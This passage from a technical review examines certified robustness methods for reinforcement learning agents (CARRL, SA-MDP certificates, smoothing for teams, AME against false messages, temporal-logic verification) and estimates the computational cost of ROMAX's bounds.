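CARRL also limits how much the agent loses by not knowing the true state. If $Q_u$ is a proved upper bound, the chosen action is worse than the best action for the true state by at most

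$$\max_{a_j} Q_u(\hat s,a_j) - Q_l(\hat s,a)$$

For example, if the highest upper bound is 0.9 and the chosen action's lower bound is 0.6, the loss is at most 0.3. The proof applies to the network's action-values, which Everett and colleagues assume training has made correct. Like a bound on ROMAX's critic, it therefore does not by itself bound the loss in true return.

In CARRL's main test, an agent with 11 possible changes of direction tries to reach a goal without hitting one other agent. Its network has two layers of 64 neurons, like ROMAX's critics. CARRL reduced collisions when an adversary or random noise distorted the other agent's position. If the permitted error was too large, however, the agent became too cautious. With a permitted error of 2.0, it ran away and never reached its goal. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 200, an attack reduced the unprotected agent's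 score to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200 when the permitted error was slightly larger than the attack.

When Everett and colleagues replaced CARRL's quick bound with the tighter one from a linear programme, the agent chose the same action more than 99% of the time for permitted errors below 0.1. This is some reason to think that loose bounds do little harm when the perturbation set is small. The result may not carry over to ROMAX, however, because CARRL's quick bound is a linear relaxation, while most of ROMAX's mixture is IBP.

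CARRL also reduced collisions with an agent that actively steered towards the protected agent's projected position, because an agent that allows for errors in another agent's position keeps a greater distance from it. But the proof covers only where the other agent is now, not where it will go next.

### Proving that an action stays the same

A different approach certifies the policy's choice directly. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) study an adversary that alters what an agent sees but not the true state. They call this problem a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

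Such an adversary can make a good policy worse than a random one. In one three-state example, the best ordinary policy is worth 100 points. An adversary that can make any state look like any other reduces this to zero by making the agent always take the wrong action. An agent that ignores its observations and chooses at random is worth 50 points with or without the adversary. Zhang and colleagues also prove that there may be no single policy that is best in every state against the strongest adversary.

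They then bound the damage to any fixed policy. Suppose altering the observation changes the probability of any set of actions by at most $d$. The value of a state then falls by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, d$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front of $d$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. Since no value can fall by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$, the limit tells us something only if $d$ is below about 1%. For a deterministic policy, $d$ is either 0 or 1. The limit is then useful only if the adversary can't change the agent's action at all.

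For an agent with a short list of actions, a verifier can try to prove exactly this by showing that the action with the highest value keeps its lead for every permitted observation. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with verification bounds on four video games and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255:

| | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score without attack | 21 | 30 | 1,235 | 44,638 |
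| Average score under a 50-step gradient attack | 21 | 30 | 1,235 | 44,678 |
| Share of actions proved unchangeable | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |

None of the attacks did visible damage, but the proofs cover less than half of the actions in *RoadRunner*. The gap between resisting attacks and having a proof is even wider for agents trained with gradient search instead of verification bounds. In *Pong*, one such agent also kept its perfect score of 21 under a ten-step attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of its actions.

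If the verifier certifies every action in a game, the adversary can't change any of them, so the score is guaranteed. This was possible in *Pong*. In *BankHeist*, a game of 1,000 decisions would have about 16 uncertified ones. If the adversary could choose between two actions at each of these, there could be more than 65,000 games to check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that certifying the reward is infeasible for most reinforcement learning tasks.

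With continuous actions, the verifier instead bounds how far the action can move. Such a bound could be used to set ε in ROMAX, which treats it as a setting to tune. If the predators' own sensors may be wrong by a known amount, a verifier could bound how far their actions would shift as a result. Basing ε on that bound would give the perturbation set a physical justification.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also show that a training critic can be a poor guide to what harms an agent. A simulated two-legged walker scored 4,620 without an attack and 4,589 under an attack guided by its training critic. Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate critic to predict this policy's returns, penalizing large changes in the critic's output when an action moved by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack guided by the new critic reduced the score to 914. Part of the difference may arise because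 the original critic rates states and doesn't take actions as inputs. Even so, a certificate for a training critic may show little possible damage because the critic has failed to learn what is dangerous.

### Smoothing certificates for teams

A large network may be too hard to verify exactly, but we can always run it many times, and Mu and colleagues use this to certify cooperative teams. Each agent takes the action its policy chooses most often across 10,000 noisy copies of its observation. The larger that action's lead over the other actions, the further an attacker would have to move the observation to change the result.

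If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning action has probability at least $p_A$, and every other action has probability at most $p_B$, then the agent's choice stays the same for any change to its observation with a Euclidean length up to

$$d = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the observation can move by 0.128. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, statistics can only show with 99% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.9995, so $d$ can't exceed about 0.33. More noise can increase $d$, but it also makes each vote less informed.

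The guarantee applies to the voting policy, which may act differently from the original policy. It is also statistical, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. These chances add up in a team because every agent needs a certificate at every step. A game with four agents and 25 steps requires 100 tests. If each has a 1% chance of error and the tests are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

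Mu and colleagues reduce this problem for individual states with a standard procedure that limits the expected share of false certificates. Before applying it, they multiply each agent's p-value, which measures how weak the evidence is, by the agent's importance to the team's reward. This step seems hard to justify, because dividing all rewards by ten would also divide the importance and the adjusted p-value by ten, making the same evidence seem stronger. The certificate for a state also doesn't cover agents that failed the test, because the certified distance is the smallest among those that passed.

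A search tree gives the bound on the reward over a whole game. When the vote for an agent's action is too close to certify, the search follows the top two actions, and it returns the lowest total reward it finds. This handles uncertified actions like those in *BankHeist*, as long as there aren't too many. The published algorithm applies the 1% error level to each test separately, so the confidence in the bound for a whole game can be much lower than 99%. It also follows only one outcome of each joint action, which is enough only if the game itself has no randomness.

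The main experiments use two small games and two training methods, QMIX and the simpler VDN, which just adds up the agents' individual action-values. With σ = 0.1, the results were:

| Method and game | Agents | Certified change per observation | Certified team reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
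| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The certified reward is equal to, or very close to, the reward under attack, so these bounds are tight. QMIX tolerates larger changes than VDN but has much lower guaranteed rewards. On Switch, its guaranteed reward is −20, which is too low to be useful. Further experiments cover a traffic game with up to ten agents.

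*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* extends a related smoothing method for single agents to those that dislike risk. In place of the expected reward, it certifies

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]$$

where $X$ is the total reward and β is negative. The more negative β is, the more bad outcomes count. If an agent has an equal chance of 0 or 10 points, the expected reward is 5, but the certified quantity is 2.8 with β = −0.2 and 1.2 with β = −0.6.

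The attacker has a single budget for the whole episode, and the paper assumes that the attacker spends all of it on the first observation. This makes the problem much easier, because the proof only has to compare two distributions of the first observation. But it also means the certificate doesn't cover an attacker that waits for a critical moment.

The proof's bound also loosens quickly as the budget grows. For one kind of budget, it allows the attacker to change the probability of any set of outcomes by up to $2\Phi(\varepsilon/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of the conversion above. In the Lunar Lander game, σ is 0.05, so a budget of 0.1 allows a change of 68 percentage points and a budget of 0.2 allows a change of 95, while the experiments use budgets up to 1.

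Agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than ordinary agents, even when the test measured expected reward. In Lunar Lander, the bounds rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the agent became too cautious. A simpler task, in which an agent decides when to repair a machine, suggests why moderate caution helps. The cautious agent learns to repair the machine earlier, so a small error in the reported wear is less likely to change its decision.

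### False messages

Some agents also act on messages from other agents. A predator might learn from its teammates where the prey is, and a hacked radio could send it to the wrong side of the map. A small ball around the true message models this threat poorly, because an attacker can replace the whole message.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, instead assume a limit on how many messages are false. (This Sun is not the first author of ROMAX.) Their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), trains a policy to act on a few randomly chosen messages at a time. During play, the agent runs this policy on every possible set of that many messages and combines the resulting actions, by majority vote if they are discrete or by taking the median of each component if they are continuous.

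Suppose there are ten agents, so each receives nine messages, and the policy uses two at a time. There are 36 possible pairs. If two messages are false, 15 pairs contain at least one of them and 21 pairs are entirely honest. With continuous actions, the honest pairs are a majority, so the median must lie within the range of actions that they suggest. In general, with $N$ agents, $C$ false messages and $k$ messages per selection, the condition is

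$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac12\binom{N-1}{k}$$

With three false messages, only 15 of the 36 pairs contain no false message, so the proof fails. A policy that uses one message at a time could tolerate up to four false messages out of nine, but it would have less information for each decision.

With discrete actions, the winning action needs at least 16 of the 36 votes, one more than the false messages could affect, so at least one honest pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step without knowing which messages are false.

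The guarantee is that the agent's action matches what some selection of honest messages would suggest, or falls between such suggestions. This is usually sensible. In an example from Sun, Zheng and colleagues, if honest messages suggest driving at 40 or 50 miles per hour, 45 should also be safe. But if the car has to avoid an obstacle, and some honest selections suggest swerving left while others suggest swerving right, the median could send it straight ahead. For this reason, the proof for continuous actions limits the loss of reward only up to a constant that depends on the environment. For discrete actions, if the voting condition holds at every step, the reward is at least the worst that the trained policy could get with honest selections, which may be low.

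The tests of AME used nine agents that search for food and ten distributors that manage stocks of three products for 300 buyers. Attackers learned to send the messages that most reduced one agent's reward. With one or two false messages, AME's reward was close to its reward without an attack. With three, it still did better than the same policy without a defence, although the guarantee no longer applied. Under attack, undefended agents and agents trained against learned attackers sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate.

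AME's approach doesn't transfer to opponents' actions. An agent can avoid harm from a false message by outvoting it, but a predator that moves differently changes the state of the game even if the prey ignores it.

### Unsafe behaviour over time

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification methods into step-wise and multi-step ones. Step-wise verification checks a single decision. For a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, it might prove that the robot never chooses "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise. Multi-step verification also covers what can happen afterward, so it would have to prove that no sequence of readings and moves ends in a collision. Dangers that build up over several steps, like the predator that crept up on the prey, require multi-step verification.

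A bound on a critic at one position, CARRL's bounds, and the certified actions in the video games are all step-wise. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step. According to the survey, there are no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods, and the main obstacle is the number of situations that can arise as the policy and its environment interact.

Some step-wise methods search for all the inputs on which a policy fails, so a designer can see where the problem is. In a simulated flying task, PREMAP found 78.7% of the unsafe region without including any safe inputs. RF-ProVe, a sampling method, found 90.1%, but about 0.3% of the region it marked as unsafe was safe. Such methods could be applied to a critic to map which combinations of predator pushes would take the prey's value below a required level.

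*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies several agents, including agents with memory, over many steps. It expresses requirements in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A designer can require that a robot always stays in a safe area, or that it eventually reaches its target and stays there for ten steps.

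Their model doesn't need probabilities. Given the current state and the agents' actions, it specifies a set of possible next states, and a proof has to cover all of them:

$$x^{t} \in \tau\big(x^{t-1},a_1^{t-1},\ldots,a_n^{t-1}\big)$$

A proof that allows for every legal predator move could cover opponents with a wholly different strategy. It would treat the prey as the only agent and the predators as part of the environment, with $\tau$ containing every state that legal predator moves could produce. A proof that the prey avoids collisions for 25 steps would then hold against every predator policy. It would fail from positions where a predator is about to hit the prey, so the useful result would be a set of starting positions from which the prey is safe.

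The method needs the environment to be described by linear inequalities, with a finite number of cases. ReLU networks can be described this way exactly, but Tag's round obstacles would have to be approximated. A proof would then apply to the real game only if the approximation included everything that can happen in it.

For requirements with a fixed time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the question always has a computable answer. One of their algorithms carries ranges forward from step to step, much as IBP carries them from layer to layer. It can prove a requirement but can't disprove one, and its errors can build up. If each step made the ranges an extra 10% too wide, they would be almost 11 times too wide after 25 steps. The other algorithm gives exact answers by solving a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of variables grows in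 proportion to the number of steps, and the difficulty of solving the programme can grow much faster.

Without a time limit, no algorithm can answer the question in every case. Some cases can still be solved, for example when the verifier finds a set of safe states that the system can never leave. Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on single-agent and multi-agent environments from the Gymnasium and PettingZoo libraries. For requirements with a time limit, their methods were up to ten times faster than earlier ones.

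An agent with memory is harder to verify because it can act differently on the same observation, depending on what it saw before. A verifier must therefore consider every memory the agent could have, but the simple ranges used to cover them also include memories that no real history could produce, which can cause false alarms. Marzari and colleagues suggest giving up certainty where necessary and proving only that unsafe behaviour is unlikely.

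Marzari and colleagues also propose a definition of safety for cooperative teams, in which a team fails if any agent takes an unsafe action given some memory it could actually have. A verifier can then check the agents one at a time. But two robots that can each enter a narrow gap safely alone might collide if they enter together, and the researchers ask when separate checks are enough. They leave games with hostile opponents as an open problem, and note that strategic opponents would change both what verification means and how hard it is.

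### Changed rules of movement

The physics may also differ from those in training, for example if the floor is slippery or the robot is heavier. ROMAX's certificate doesn't cover such changes, because the critic's weights reflect the physics of the training simulator.

Distributionally robust Markov games address this threat. They replace the single rule for the probability of each next state with a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible rules, and each agent tries to maximise its expected return under the worst of them:

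$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t\Big]$$

Suppose a move by the prey has a 10% chance of a collision in the simulator, and the true probability may differ by up to 5 percentage points. The agent then plans for a 15% chance, and its expected loss from the collision rises from 1 point to 1.5.

The resulting value covers the whole game, unlike a bound on a critic, as long as the designer has chosen a set large enough to include the true rule. If the set is too large, the agent prepares for physics that could never occur and becomes overly cautious, as CARRL's agent did when it ran away from its goal. Proofs of this kind also usually assume a finite number of states and actions, which excludes the continuous form of tag.

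### The guarantees compared

| Threat | What is certified | Kind of guarantee | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to opponents' actions (ROMAX) | Critic's output in one position | Proof for one step | Four agents, without published certificates |
| Opponents with a different strategy (Bayesian training) | Nothing | None; training against several classes of hostile policy | Not applicable |
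| Altered observations (CARRL) | Network's action-values | Proof for one decision, assuming the values are correct | Two agents, one of them protected |
| Altered observations (SA-MDP) | Agent's choice of action | Proof for one decision; covers the reward if every action passes | One agent playing video games |
| Altered observations (team smoothing) | Actions and reward of a team that votes over noisy observations | Statistical | Ten agents |
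| Altered observations (risk-sensitive smoothing) | Expected utility of one agent's total reward | Statistical, assuming only the first observation changes | One agent |
| False messages (AME) | Agent's action, and a limit on lost reward | Proof, if few enough messages are false | Ten agents |
| Unsafe behaviour over time (temporal logic) | Behaviour of the whole system | Proof for a piecewise-linear model of the environment | Multi-agent PettingZoo environments |
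| Changed physics (distributionally robust games) | Worst-case expected return | Proof, usually for finitely many states and actions | Mostly small finite games |

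## How much does certification add to the cost of training?

Sun and colleagues report that certification adds about 8% to ROMAX's running time, measured per training iteration against MADDPG and averaged over several random seeds. By a count of operations, the bounds roughly double the arithmetic that learning requires. The overall increase is probably much smaller because learning takes up only a small part of each iteration.

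### What the ratio leaves out

Sun and colleagues thank Amazon Web Services for computing support but don't name the hardware. They also don't define an iteration, give any times in seconds, or say how much of the time goes to simulating the game and how much to training the networks. The ratio depends largely on that split. Suppose the bounds double the time spent training the networks. If that training took half of each iteration without the bounds, the ratio is 1.5, and if it took 8%, the ratio is 1.08.

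The total computing time for a finished policy depends on the time per iteration, the number of iterations training needs, and the number of complete runs it takes to find good settings. Trying every combination of three values each for ε, κ and β would take 27 runs, which adds far more time than an extra 8% per run.

### Counting the operations

The prey's critic in tag has 82 inputs. Sun and colleagues give the width of their hidden layers, 64, but not their number. With two hidden layers, one forward pass through the critic takes

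$$82\times64 + 64\times64 + 64 = 9{,}408$$

multiplications. The prey's actor needs 5,312 and each predator's actor 5,440. As a rule of thumb, computing how an output changes with a network's inputs costs about as much as a forward pass, and computing how it changes with the weights costs as much again. For a single record, one MADDPG update of the prey then takes:

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
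| Choosing all four agents' next actions | 21,600 |
| Evaluating the critic's copy in the next position | 9,400 |
| Evaluating the critic and adjusting its weights | 28,200 |
| Choosing the prey's action and adjusting the actor's weights | 15,900 |
| Evaluating that action with the critic and computing the gradient | 18,800 |
| **Total** | **about 94,000** |

IBP takes about twice as long as a forward pass, according to Zhang and colleagues, because it computes two numbers for every neuron. CROWN-IBP adds one backward pass per output, and a critic has only one output. ROMAX's mixture of the two bounds therefore takes about three passes, or 28,200 multiplications.

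ROMAX computes this mixture twice per update. The first bound goes into the critic's target and requires no further computation. The second goes into the actor's objective, so ROMAX also computes its gradient, which takes roughly another 28,200 multiplications. Finding the centre of the perturbation set takes 16,300 more, because ROMAX must compute the actions the predators' current policies would take. The extra work comes to about 101,000 multiplications, slightly more than the entire MADDPG update.

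If running time were proportional to the number of multiplications, learning would take 2.07 times as long in ROMAX as in MADDPG. An overall ratio of 1.08 would then mean that learning takes only about 7.5% of a MADDPG iteration. This is plausible because the program simulates the game one step at a time, while the hardware can process all 1,024 records of a batch together. The program may also have updated the agents less often than ROMAX's published algorithm, which updates every agent after every step of play. With a much faster simulator, the overall ratio would be closer to 2.

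A program written for critics could reduce the computation for each bound by about a third, because most of a critic's inputs are fixed. It would not have to carry ranges for those inputs through the first layer or compute their coefficients in the backward pass.

### Tighter bounds and deeper critics

For a network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons and $n_L$ outputs, Zhang and colleagues give these costs:

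$$\text{CROWN: } O\big(Ln^2(Ln+n_L)\big)\qquad\qquad \text{CROWN-IBP: } O\big(Ln^2\,n_L\big)$$

A forward pass takes $O(Ln^2)$ time. When $n_L=1$, the running time of CROWN-IBP grows at the same rate, while CROWN takes about $Ln$ times as long because it runs a separate backward pass from every hidden neuron.

These formulas leave out constant factors. Counting multiplications directly for a critic with 82 inputs and 64 neurons per hidden layer gives the following costs, measured in forward passes through the same critic:

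| Hidden layers | ROMAX's mixture | Full CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 74 |
| 3 | 3 | 140 |
| 4 | 3 | 205 |

More agents also mean more work. Each agent has its own critic, and each critic needs two bounds per record. The critics also become wider, because every agent adds its own observation and action and lengthens the observations of the others. If tag keeps one prey and two obstacles, the cost of the bounds grows like this:

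| Predators | Critic inputs | Free inputs (prey's critic) | Bounds per step of play | Multiplications for bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82 | 15 | 8,192 | 1× |
| 6 | 187 | 30 | 14,336 | 3.0× |
| 9 | 328 | 45 | 20,480 | 6.7× |

The computation MADDPG itself needs grows almost as fast. By the same count, going from three predators to nine raises the ratio of ROMAX's learning computation to MADDPG's only from about 2.1 to 2.2. A team with enough compute to run MADDPG with ten agents can probably compute ROMAX's bounds too, though the bounds will be looser.

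### The alternatives to a cheap bound

Each step of a gradient search costs about two passes, one to evaluate the critic and one to compute the gradient. For the critic with two hidden layers, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Forward passes per record | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, as in M3DDPG | 2 | Upper bound on the minimum |
| ROMAX's mixture | 3 | Proved lower bound |
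| 20 gradient steps | 40 | Upper bound |
| Full CROWN | 74 | Proved lower bound, usually tighter |
| 20 gradient steps from each of ten starting points | 400 | Upper bound, usually tighter |

ROMAX's bound thus takes little more computation than M3DDPG's single step, and much less than a thorough search. In practice, the slowdown from a thorough search varies. In Nie and colleagues' single-agent experiment, 15 to 20 gradient steps per search made training take 2.9 times as long. Liang and colleagues used 50 steps in simulated robot tasks and found that the search added little overhead.

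Solving a linear programme for every record would be much slower. For this critic, each programme has about 143 variables, one for each free input and one for each hidden neuron. A 25-step game requires 204,800 bounds. If a solver took one millisecond per programme, one game would take almost three and a half minutes on one processor, and 10,000 games would take 24 days. That doesn't include the extra programmes needed to find tight ranges for the second hidden layer.

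The running time of branch-and-bound varies because the number of parts it must examine depends on the critic and the position. Even at a tenth of a second per record, branch-and-bound would add 5.7 hours to every game. Sun and colleagues also mention semidefinite relaxations, which give tighter bounds than linear ones but need more computation.

### Measured training times

Training times for image classifiers give a better idea of how much time bounds add, because the training doesn't involve a simulator. Xu and colleagues measured them with auto_LiRPA, the software that ROMAX uses. For eight combinations of network and dataset, training with IBP took 1.9 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training. With an added backward pass from a single output, training took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training and used 2.3 to 4.2 times as much memory.

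The single output came from a technique called loss fusion. A classifier normally needs a bound for each class, but Xu and colleagues directly bounded the loss, which is one number. Without loss fusion, two of the eight combinations took 4.7 and 9.0 times as long as ordinary training, and the other six ran out of memory. A critic doesn't need loss fusion because it already outputs one number. ROMAX may slow learning by less than these figures, because it needs the gradient of the bound only with respect to the agent's action, whereas training a classifier requires the gradient with respect to every weight.

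Zhang and colleagues compared IBP and CROWN-IBP with the convex adversarial polytope, a linear relaxation that, like full CROWN, runs backward passes for the hidden layers. Total training times for three of their classifiers of handwritten digits, on one graphics processor, were:

| Classifier | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Full linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (A) | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 28 minutes |
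| Medium (L) | 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 9.9 hours |
| Large (O) | 17 minutes | 61 minutes | 44.7 hours |

The full relaxation took 7 times as long as IBP for the smallest network and 156 times as long for the large one. It would have been even slower without random projections, which replace some of its calculations with estimates.

Reinforcement learning with bounds has fewer published timings. Liang and colleagues trained three robust versions of DQN, a standard method for video games, on the same hardware for 6 million frames each. SA-DQN is the method that Zhang and colleagues developed for altered observations, and RADIAL-DQN is the version of Oikarinen and colleagues' RADIAL-RL for such games. The scores are for *BankHeist* with changes of up to 3/255 per pixel:

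| Method | Training time | Ordinary score | Score under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Not timed in this comparison | 1,308 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | About 35 hours | 1,245 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | About 17 hours | 1,178 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | About 18 hours | 1,220 | 754 |

WocaR-DQN took only an hour longer to train than RADIAL-DQN, although it trains an extra critic to estimate the worst case. SA-DQN took about twice as long as either. One reason may be that it bounds the difference in Q-value between the chosen action and every alternative, so the computation grows with the number of actions. The comparison doesn't include a training time for plain DQN, so it doesn't show how much time the bounds added.

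Bounds can also save training time when they replace a trained attacker. On three of four simulated robots, Liang and colleagues' method converged in half the time of the strongest earlier method, which alternates between training the agent and training an attacker. On the fourth, it took 32% less time. An attacker learns by playing the game, which requires extra simulation, while the worst-case critic learns from data the program already has.

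A program doesn't have to compute bounds throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues applied their method for altered observations to DDPG, they trained without it for the first million of 2 million steps. They then enlarged the permitted changes over 500,000 steps and kept them at full size for the rest. If the bounds double the time per step while in use, this schedule makes the whole run take 1.5 times as long. Sun and colleagues list 0.1 as a maximum for ε, which suggests they also varied it during training, but they don't give a schedule.

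### Auditing a finished policy

Training needs a huge number of bounds quickly, whereas an audit after training needs far fewer, and each can take much longer. Checking 10,000 positions for one agent takes less than a twentieth of the bounds that ROMAX computes in a single game. With full CROWN, the check requires about 7 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a few seconds. Branch-and-bound with a limit of 20 seconds per position would take at most 56 hours on one machine, and less if the verifier settles some positions early. Allowing the same 20 seconds for every bound in training could add up to 47 days per game.

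An audit doesn't require training with bounds, so a designer could audit an ordinary MADDPG critic in the same way. But any further training requires a new audit.

The cost also depends on what the designer wants to know. Marzari and colleagues compile running times for PREMAP, RF-ProVe and similar methods. Mapping all of a policy's unsafe inputs, as these do, is harder than checking one position. For a network that advises aircraft to climb or descend to avoid a collision, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three-quarters. Three approximate methods, each of which found about 90% of the unsafe region, took between 0.3 and 12.8 seconds. They were slower on other tasks:

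| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 12.8 s | 0.65 s | 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole | 32 s | 2 s | 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 85 s | 12 s | 59 s |
| Rejoining another aircraft in flight | 656 s | 260 s | 66 s |

The two sampling methods, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe, had errors of up to 0.5%. For simpler yes-or-no questions about a single decision, Marzari and colleagues find that bound propagation methods consistently outperform exact solvers as the number of questions grows.

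### Return lost in ordinary play

A policy trained to withstand harmful opponents may earn less against ordinary ones. ROMAX was tested in two games and had such a loss in physical deception but not in predator-prey. In physical deception, ROMAX pairs earned 0.338 per step against adversaries trained with MADDPG, 30% less than the 0.482 that MADDPG pairs earned. Part of this difference may come from the MADDPG pairs' familiarity with those adversaries, since M3DDPG pairs also did best against adversaries trained with their own method.

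Sun and colleagues don't report how these returns change with ε or κ. The direction is easy to see in the earlier example of policy C, with an ordinary value of 5 and a bound of 0, and policy D, with an ordinary value of 3 and a bound of 1. Training prefers D when

$$3(1-\kappa)+\kappa > 5(1-\kappa),\qquad\text{that is, when } \kappa > \tfrac23$$

Above this weight, the agent gives up 2 points of ordinary value to raise the bound by 1. This can be a bad trade if the bound is loose. Suppose C's true worst case is 1.5 but the verifier fails to prove it, while D's bound is exact. D is then worse than C both in ordinary play and in the worst case, but training with a high κ still selects D.

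Image classifiers lose more ordinary accuracy when trained to withstand larger perturbations, and less when trained with tighter bounds. For small colour photographs, the ordinary error of Zhang and colleagues' largest classifier was 28.5% when they trained it for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, 54.0% for 8/255 and 67.2% for 16/255. (They used the tighter bound throughout training only in the first case.) At 8/255, classifiers with a verified error of 70% had an ordinary error of about 55% when trained with IBP alone, but only about 45% when trained with CROWN-IBP. ROMAX relies mostly on IBP, so it may lose more return than necessary, though its small perturbation set limits the loss.

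In single-agent reinforcement learning, too much caution can be very costly, as with CARRL's agent that ran away from its goal and RADIAL's collapse in *RoadRunner* when it demanded too much separation between actions. With well-chosen settings, though, the loss is often small. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, another standard method, and with two robust versions that limit how much the policy's actions change when its observations do. One version uses verification bounds to estimate the largest change, and the other uses a ten-step gradient search with added noise. They tried six weights for the robustness term. The table gives the average score in ordinary play, followed by the lowest under any of five attacks:

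| Robot | PPO | With bounds | With gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 733 | 3,704 / 1,224 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 / 914 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,401 / 4,690 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

Training with bounds lowered the ordinary score only for the walker, by 3%. It raised the humanoid's score by 21%, perhaps because smoother policies are easier to learn when observations consist of hundreds of numbers. But training with gradient search gave the higher score under attack for all three robots. With DDPG, bounds did better under attack in two of five tasks, and search did better in the other three. On this evidence, training with proved bounds doesn't reliably produce a more robust policy than training with a good search, so even a designer who wants certificates could train with search and use verification only for the audit.
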